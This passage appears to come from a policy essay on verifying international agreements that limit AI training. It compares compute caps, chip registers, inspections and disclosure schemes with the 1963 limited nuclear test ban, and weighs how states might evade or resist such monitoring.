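Registers also omit chips that a government chooses not to declare. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that a nuclear inspection system designed around declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system considerably after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

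One remedy is the challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties the right to demand such inspections, and the host cannot refuse them, but no country has ever used this right. Under the draft AI agreement, an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections and decide by consensus. As written, the draft would let either country block an inspection of itself, which is the veto the Soviet Union asked for in 1959.

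### Checking what the chips were used for

Inspectors can't verify a limit on training just by counting chips, because most chips that run models can also train them. The simplest check is for the data centre to log its work and let inspectors repeat a sample of that work on computers they trust. If the results match, the log is probably accurate. Small differences between runs make exact comparison difficult, and the inspectors may have to handle secret code and data.

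Inspectors could avoid seeing the secrets by taking measurements outside the data centre's computers. With current methods, chips exchange much more data with each other in training than in inference, so power use and network traffic give some indication of which is happening. Governments could also require slow connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could run models but not train large ones. MIRI considers such indirect methods hard to make reliable against an operator trying to deceive the inspectors, especially as training methods change.

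A more ambitious approach would let a country prove what its chips did without revealing its data. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, describe how it could work:

1. As the chips work, a device records a short code calculated from the data they use. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but any later change to the data would produce a different code.
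2. The operator then takes the original data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have helped to build and guard.
3. Software there confirms that the data match the codes and checks whether the work followed the rules.
4. The other side receives the result of the check but never sees the data.

The device could be part of the AI chip or separate from it. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing that could produce the codes, but it is uncertain whether it could resist the best state hackers. New security features would take years to design and spread, and nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices on the network cables could use older, simpler chips that both sides could inspect. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install these in as little as several months of concentrated work, though they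 say the cost and difficulty of doing this on a large scale are unknown.

The neutral data centre may be harder. It would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets, and Harack and colleagues know of no public solution to the security problems this creates. Engineers have made some progress on the recording devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for recording everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. Like other methods of this kind, it works only on chips the inspectors know about.

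### What the Oxford Martin report found verifiable

Harack and colleagues assumed that developers would be able to split training between many small data centres, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even that work. All four assumptions make verification harder. Their report then rates six examples of agreements.

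| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
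| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that governments could verify today all concern sharing, and none would stop anyone from training a more powerful model. A rule on training belongs to the fifth row, where the "yes" holds only if governments pay for new devices and at least one neutral data centre, and if the security problems can be solved.

A cruder option is for governments to restrict how many chips an operator connects together. Inspectors could check the wiring without learning anything about the work. Harack and colleagues cite one estimate that such limits could make forbidden training about a hundred times more expensive. But the limits would also hamper legitimate work, and the report concludes that they could discourage very large training runs but probably not ban them. A government that wanted a ban with less disruption would have to allow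 closer monitoring.

Rules are harder to verify once a model has been trained. Small changes to a finished model need little computing power, so once copies are widely available, nobody can control every change. Rules on how people use models are even harder to verify, because the same request may be harmless from one user and dangerous from another, and inspectors would have to see a lot more private information.

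Harack and colleagues are most pessimistic about verifying agreements on weapons. A drone moves around and may carry its AI on board, and an army will not want foreigners to examine how the drone works. They expect political resistance to remain severe even with the best available verification methods.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues started from what they think would prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They then asked what verification this would require. Their draft sets three limits on training:

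- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. The developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing.

Developers could train below 10²² FLOP without approval. The upper limit is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make future models more capable with the same compute.

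The 16-chip rule follows from these limits. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues admit that the rule would be hard to enforce. They expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become "quite difficult" below 100. They propose that national authorities look for the smaller sites using sales records, interviews and police powers, with international inspectors watching. This would work only if a government wanted to find the hidden chips in its own country.

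They also consider phasing the rule in. Governments could register sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. They cite the 1963 treaty's omission of underground tests as a precedent for matching obligations to what can be verified. But they see this only as a temporary stage before the rule covers small sites too, and worry that it would give governments time to hide chips.

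As a concession to secrecy, the draft would allow military and intelligence data centres to have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues recognise that other countries might find this unfair. It would also weaken verification at the sites where a government could most easily keep a secret.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the 1963 treaty. It would first have to give up its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, or let inspectors see them disabled. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could act to stop it, with military force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but say governments lacked the political will to adopt it.

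### Rules on research

The draft also restricts research, because a limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips, but one with 120 would look like any other building. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of normal progress.

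Some of the banned research would not make AI more capable. For example, Scher and colleagues would forbid work on training a model across many scattered sites because it would make the compute limit impossible to check. This ban would stop a technology from developing in a way that defeats their monitoring, rather than narrow the rule or improve the monitoring.

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. Researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works at large scale, so inspectors have a better chance of detecting that work.

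Scher relies more on people than on machines. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide have the skills to advance leading AI models. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, search warrants, auditors inside companies and software that checks research code. Whistleblowers come first among the measures against secret projects. The example is an American financial regulator that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010.

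Scher guesses that making this research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A reduction that large is more plausible for companies and universities than for a secret government programme, whose researchers would have official protection. Some of the measures would also be very intrusive, and Scher accepts that some may prove undesirable.

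AI is making the human approach less reliable. In 2025 Scher and colleagues could focus on training because existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. By June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of this research, perhaps all of it, when an agreement came into force. Inspectors cannot interview a copied program as they would a scientist, and they would have to monitor what models are used for as well as how developers train them. MIRI's researchers had already described monitoring use as much harder than checking for new training.

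### Starting with a limited system

Baker made an early case for starting with what governments can already check. Baker compared three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of weapons, American–Soviet limits on missiles, and test bans. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures, and each had grown out of weaker ones. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear site in a country. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

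Baker recommended that governments first build an incomplete system for AI chips, with legal powers that they could extend quickly if they became more worried, and that they develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Baker thought that, with this preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments had managed with nuclear weapons. The comparison covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and Baker noted that governments cared less about AI risks than nuclear ones. The nuclear record may also look better than it was, because it omits any undiscovered violations.

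Several proposals from 2026 begin with disclosure. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that companies regularly report how much compute they use for research, safety work and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips depends on these audited reports, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody was monitoring.

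In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how the reports could work. Companies would log each task and the computing time it used, and auditors would classify the tasks. In their example, research on more capable models drops from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent during a slowdown. They concede that their basic method could not withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut as large as the one in their example, but not a cut of a few percent.

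In October an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed that companies tell the American government how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the government had not adopted the idea and that a task force under Jay Clayton was still shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. These disclosures would start inside one country, where a government can punish a company that lies. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, similarly argue for constraints on development that others can verify and independently audit.

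Moving slowly has a drawback, however. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause the development of leading AI. In the model, they can keep the agreement as long as each gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses from the monitoring needed to deter cheating. But the world's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could catch up with the most advanced models more quickly, leaving the other country less time to respond.

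Gan estimates that the agreement could last 25.5 months if both countries also carried out matching safety research that each could verify. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they are uncomfortably close to the time that better verification might take. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure monitoring features on chips, not counting the time to manufacture them. Their draft would let the Executive Council limit chip production, which would slow the growth in computing power and give the inspectors more time.

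## Whether the test-ban approach would work for AI

The test-ban approach to AI would limit the largest training runs first, because outsiders can see the data centres they need. Smaller runs and the use of finished models would wait until governments could check those too. Few writers on AI draw this lesson from the 1963 treaty. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for phasing in their rules, and Baker includes it among the test ban treaties that might hold lessons for AI. *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions the test ban only in a footnote. The draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher named limits on nuclear testing as one of several loose precedents. Scher said these precedents show that governments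 have done similar things before, not that an AI treaty would be easy.

Of the writers who draw the parallel, Daley (2026) gives it the most weight. *Proving the Negative* begins with the dispute over three or seven inspections and points out that the 1963 treaty left out exactly the tests that required intrusive verification. Daley warns that a similar dispute could prevent an effective agreement on AI.

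### The case for starting with what outsiders can see

The best argument for the approach is that governments could agree on a limit without first settling who may inspect what. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten ways to check an agreement. A government can use some of them on its own, but others need inspectors in another country or special arrangements for chips. Governments may see inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty. An agreement that relied on satellites and intelligence gathering would avoid a dispute over inspections, as the 1963 treaty did.

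Monitoring from outside a country can also continue when relations get worse. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in August 2022 Russia halted American inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but their compliance became harder to confirm. A government can halt inspections more easily than it can stop others from photographing its data centres.

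A broad ban that nobody can check may also work badly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, with more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned the programme's scale from defectors in 1989 and 1992. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, based on five case studies of nuclear inspections, limits on long-range nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, biological weapons and export controls. None of the five covers a test ban. The cases are only loosely comparable, since biological weapons are harder to find than missiles, and we cannot tell from them how much inspectors would have helped.

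A limited agreement might also prepare the way for a wider one, as Baker hopes an incomplete system for AI chips would. The 1963 treaty did little to prepare for the wider test ban of 1996. The seismologists who laid the groundwork for that ban belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked outside the 1963 treaty. An AI agreement would have to fund such work deliberately.

### What harm a training limit would remove

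The 1963 treaty reduced fallout, a harm that the banned tests themselves caused. Moving tests underground kept most of the fallout out of the air, regardless of what weapons designers learned from them. Training an AI model does no comparable damage. The danger comes mainly from what people do with the finished model, or from what the model does.

A limit on training therefore helps only if it keeps developers from building dangerous models. That aim is comparable to slowing the arms race, which the 1963 treaty failed to do. The limit would not affect models that already exist. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that progress would continue even if governments set the limit below the compute that developers now commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

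How much this matters depends on the danger. People who mainly fear AI far more capable than today's can reply that it would probably come from a very large training run, so limiting such runs would delay it. A few years' delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer. But a limit would do almost nothing for people who mainly fear criminals or armies using existing models.

Daley suggests a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it, but could train whatever they liked. With this warning, neither government would need to fear a sudden leap by the other. Daley admits that this is a weaker bargain than a limit. It would also appeal only to governments that expect any lead to be temporary, since one that hoped for a lasting monopoly would have no reason to give its rival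 notice.

For AI, the closest equivalent to banning fallout might be a rule against harmful acts that other countries can see. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), suggest that governments manage behaviour when they cannot limit a technology. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by restricting only the most visible use of chemical and biological weapons, on the battlefield. But other countries can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Fallout did its harm gradually, over many tests, so governments could wait for evidence before acting. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe the first time someone used it, their response would come too late.

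### Whether AI development would move elsewhere

After 1963 the superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more than before. AI developers facing a limit on large training runs could likewise look for more efficient methods, split the work between sites, or use more computing power when running a finished model. How much the limit would hold them back depends on how closely a model's abilities follow its training compute.

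*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and estimated how much of the score came from compute and how much from better methods.

For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The top model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start. Improvements in methods shared across the industry were equivalent to only another 7.5-fold increase in compute. This supports a limit on the largest runs, because a developer that could not increase its compute would have found it hard to keep up.

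The results for less capable models are a stronger argument against a compute limit. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell by a factor of 50 in about two years, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have required approval for the earlier model but not for the later one, which did slightly better. With smaller developers included, the compute needed fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

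Training compute is also a poor guide to how well an individual model will score. Across 809 models, it explained only about a third of the differences in scores. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. A limit on training compute could therefore hold back the most capable models for a while, but it could not keep any particular ability out of reach for long.

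How fast a limit would weaken is less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests, estimates that better algorithms would raise capabilities every year even if training compute stayed the same. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of these gains depend on growing compute. It estimates that two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, may account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both save more compute in large runs than in small ones. If later innovations work the same way, a limit on compute would also slow the improvement in algorithms. This second estimate relies partly on extrapolation and covers only the years up to 2023.

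Developers could also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Mertens and colleagues counted only training compute, so their results do not capture this. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes it as a way to reach the most advanced capabilities without additional training, and therefore without breaking a limit on training. Governments could try to limit heavy computing at the time of use, but that limit too would weaken as models became more efficient, and it would cover the same chips that companies use to serve ordinary customers.

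Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that by dispersing their training, developers could get round rules that assume large data centres, and recommends tighter registration, chip tracking and whistleblower protection. Daley points out that hidden sites, shared training runs and improved algorithms need different remedies. Inspectors have to find a hidden site, but when several companies or countries share a run, they have to add up the parts and decide who is responsible. Better detection does not help if improved algorithms let a developer reach the forbidden result while obeying the rule.

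A company can also move to a country with looser rules, which an army cannot do. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) mention that Meta withheld a model from the European Union and that in 2025 dozens of firms asked the EU to delay its AI law. They consider this only some evidence that strict rules drive companies away.

Displacement would probably be a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear tests. Underground tests cost more, and other countries could still detect most of them with seismometers. If a limit pushed AI developers towards small, scattered sites, other governments could know less about AI development than they would without an agreement. A high limit would reduce this risk, because few developers would have a reason to avoid it, but it would also allow more powerful models.

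### Whether governments can monitor without spying

Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would see more than they had come to check. Vaynman and Volpe try to explain when this fear prevents an agreement. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use it. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals a great deal about other things.

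| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspection necessary but tolerable: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Monitoring from outside or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone", where agreements usually fail: cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

They examined 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. They judged that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The support is a little weaker than these counts suggest. Motor vehicles, for example, count as strong support because no agreement limits them, although the study lists no attempt to negotiate one.

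A technology can also move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States wanted to inspect both missile sites and space launch sites before agreeing to freeze missile numbers, because the two used the same rockets. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like space launch sites, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Satellites moved the other way once spacecraft could approach them for repairs, because a spacecraft could then also approach a satellite to destroy it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

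Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, which governments will not want rivals to read. But they studied weapons and weapon platforms and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors, so they did not test a limit on training compute. This gives only limited reason for optimism, since they also think that most of the technologies they left out are widely used and have military and civilian versions that are hard to tell apart.

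A limit on training could avoid part of the problem by covering every large run, whatever its purpose, just as the 1963 treaty covered peaceful explosions. But data-centre inspectors would still have to distinguish training from inference, and the work they inspected could include trade secrets or military projects.

Better technology might not solve this. Vaynman (2021) argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that tools that improve monitoring can also improve spying, and Daley extends the argument to AI. Even a simple record of how much a data centre computes each day could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could combine this record with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and published research. It could also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI.

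Daley expects these fears to feed on each other:

1. A government worried about spying restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The other government is left less sure that its rival is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use this uncertainty to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying.

AI would speed this up by making monitoring data more revealing and changing what inspectors have to look for. Daley therefore thinks better monitoring can leave fewer terms that both governments could accept.

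The test ban talks support only part of Daley's argument. When the Soviet Union refused staffed control posts, the United States asked to search a larger area around each event, as the argument would predict. American opponents of a ban also exploited the possibility of decoupling, which Daley cites as an example of a real technical doubt becoming a political weapon. But as seismology improved, the United States reduced its request from 20 inspections a year to seven, which narrowed the dispute but did not end it.

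The difference may be that seismometers record little except ground movement. The Americans could not have learned much about Soviet factories or airfields from a more sensitive one. Records from a data centre describe the work done there, so Daley's warning applies better to AI than to the test ban. The warning applies least to a limit that governments check only from outside, but that limit would have to be very high.

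For agreements that need more access, Daley proposes that engineers measure in advance how much sensitive information each monitoring method reveals, including when a rival asks many questions or combines several sources. The inspected country could then check what the monitors had collected and kept. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a determined government. Daley also wants both sides to jointly test possible ways of cheating before their negotiating positions harden, so that opponents have to base new demands on evidence. These measures would slow the cycle without ending it.

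### Whether there would be time to extend an agreement

Governments took 33 years to get from the limited test ban of 1963 to a comprehensive treaty in 1996, and a full ban was still worth having by then. A limited AI agreement could become useless much sooner. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) notes that the 1997 rules for inspecting chemical weapons still mostly work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

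At the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ within four years to keep the same abilities out of reach. A site too small for satellites to identify could exceed that lower limit in two weeks. An agreement that relied on satellites might therefore work for only a few years before governments needed inspectors. Governments would have somewhat longer if algorithmic progress depends on growing compute.

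Inspectors would also have to work faster than the test ban proposals required. Under the American terms of February 1963, arranging a visit could take 79 days, whereas a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in just over a day. The delay mattered less for nuclear tests because the evidence stayed underground and one test taught designers little, but a developer can copy a finished model at once. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run only after the model has been copied gives "information, not a warning", and recommends checks during training and penalties agreed in advance.

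Governments would have more warning of new data centres than of new training runs. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for one drawing a gigawatt of power allows 12 months. Satellite images could reveal the construction, but they could not give the same warning when a company switched chips it already had from serving customers to training.

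The best way to handle the problem of time is to provide for changes in the agreement from the start. The 1963 treaty was hard to change because any of its three original parties could veto an amendment. *Article IV* would instead let the treaty's technical staff change the limits through an agreed procedure. The staff could then adjust the limits as algorithms improve, but governments might not want to give them so much power over a valuable industry.

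Finke thinks governments will want a way to end or leave an agreement, since their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey specifies the conditions for ending the whole agreement. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed-term limit, during which a new organisation works out when developers can safely resume. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on how long a rival outside the agreement might need to build a data centre.

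This plan loosens a limit, whereas the test-ban approach depends on governments tightening one. Tightening is harder, because companies will have invested in whatever the first agreement allowed. The American weapons laboratories had the same interest in underground tests, which the 1963 treaty still allowed.

### How earlier verification systems developed

Baker found that strong nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, but several studies from Uppsala University in Sweden suggest that governments cannot count on this. The studies come from an event in April 2026 where about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days analysing a database of 128 agreements. Their results are useful as rough counts rather than finished research.

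Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 percent of the arms control agreements they studied have no oversight. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. New START, one of only two such agreements from the 2010s, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The researchers conclude that verification depends on brief periods when rivals feel vulnerable but also trust each other. If they are right, governments that sign a limited AI agreement may wait a long time for a chance to extend it.

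The 40 percent figure needs some care, because some treaties without a system of oversight can still be checked. The limited test ban has no verification article, yet its parties monitored each other from the start. The study also defines verified agreements as those an independent body checks, but counts missile treaties under which the two sides inspected each other among them.

*Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, examines why some governments sign treaties and then fail to ratify them. Governments were not significantly more likely to leave a treaty unratified when it had more verification mechanisms, and if anything were slightly less likely. But the database includes only agreements that negotiators completed, so this finding does not show that governments can demand inspections with little risk. A dispute over inspections can stop a treaty before anyone signs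 it, as one helped to do with a comprehensive test ban in 1963.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons got 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions that the researchers attribute to politics. The researchers chose how to weight the scores, so the ranking partly reflects their view of what matters. They expect agreements on AI to rely on reporting and a few agreed triggers for closer checks, because deep access to AI systems would be much harder to obtain.

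The number of countries also matters. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* counts 99 verification mechanisms across 33 treaties. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, use the same 99 but count 31 agreements, and neither paper explains the difference. In treaties between two countries, the parties nearly always inspect each other, while in larger treaties international inspectors do about half of the verification. Every clause in the data that forbids interference with another country's satellites or other remote monitoring comes from a two-country treaty. A wider AI agreement that relied on such monitoring would have little precedent for protecting it.

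Wan, Tefera and colleagues propose that willing countries go ahead without the most reluctant powers, as they did in negotiating the ban on cluster munitions. That treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The limited test ban was also largely effective without France and China, because the countries that had carried out most of the tests had joined. But a limit on AI training that left out the United States and China would not cover the countries with the most advanced models.
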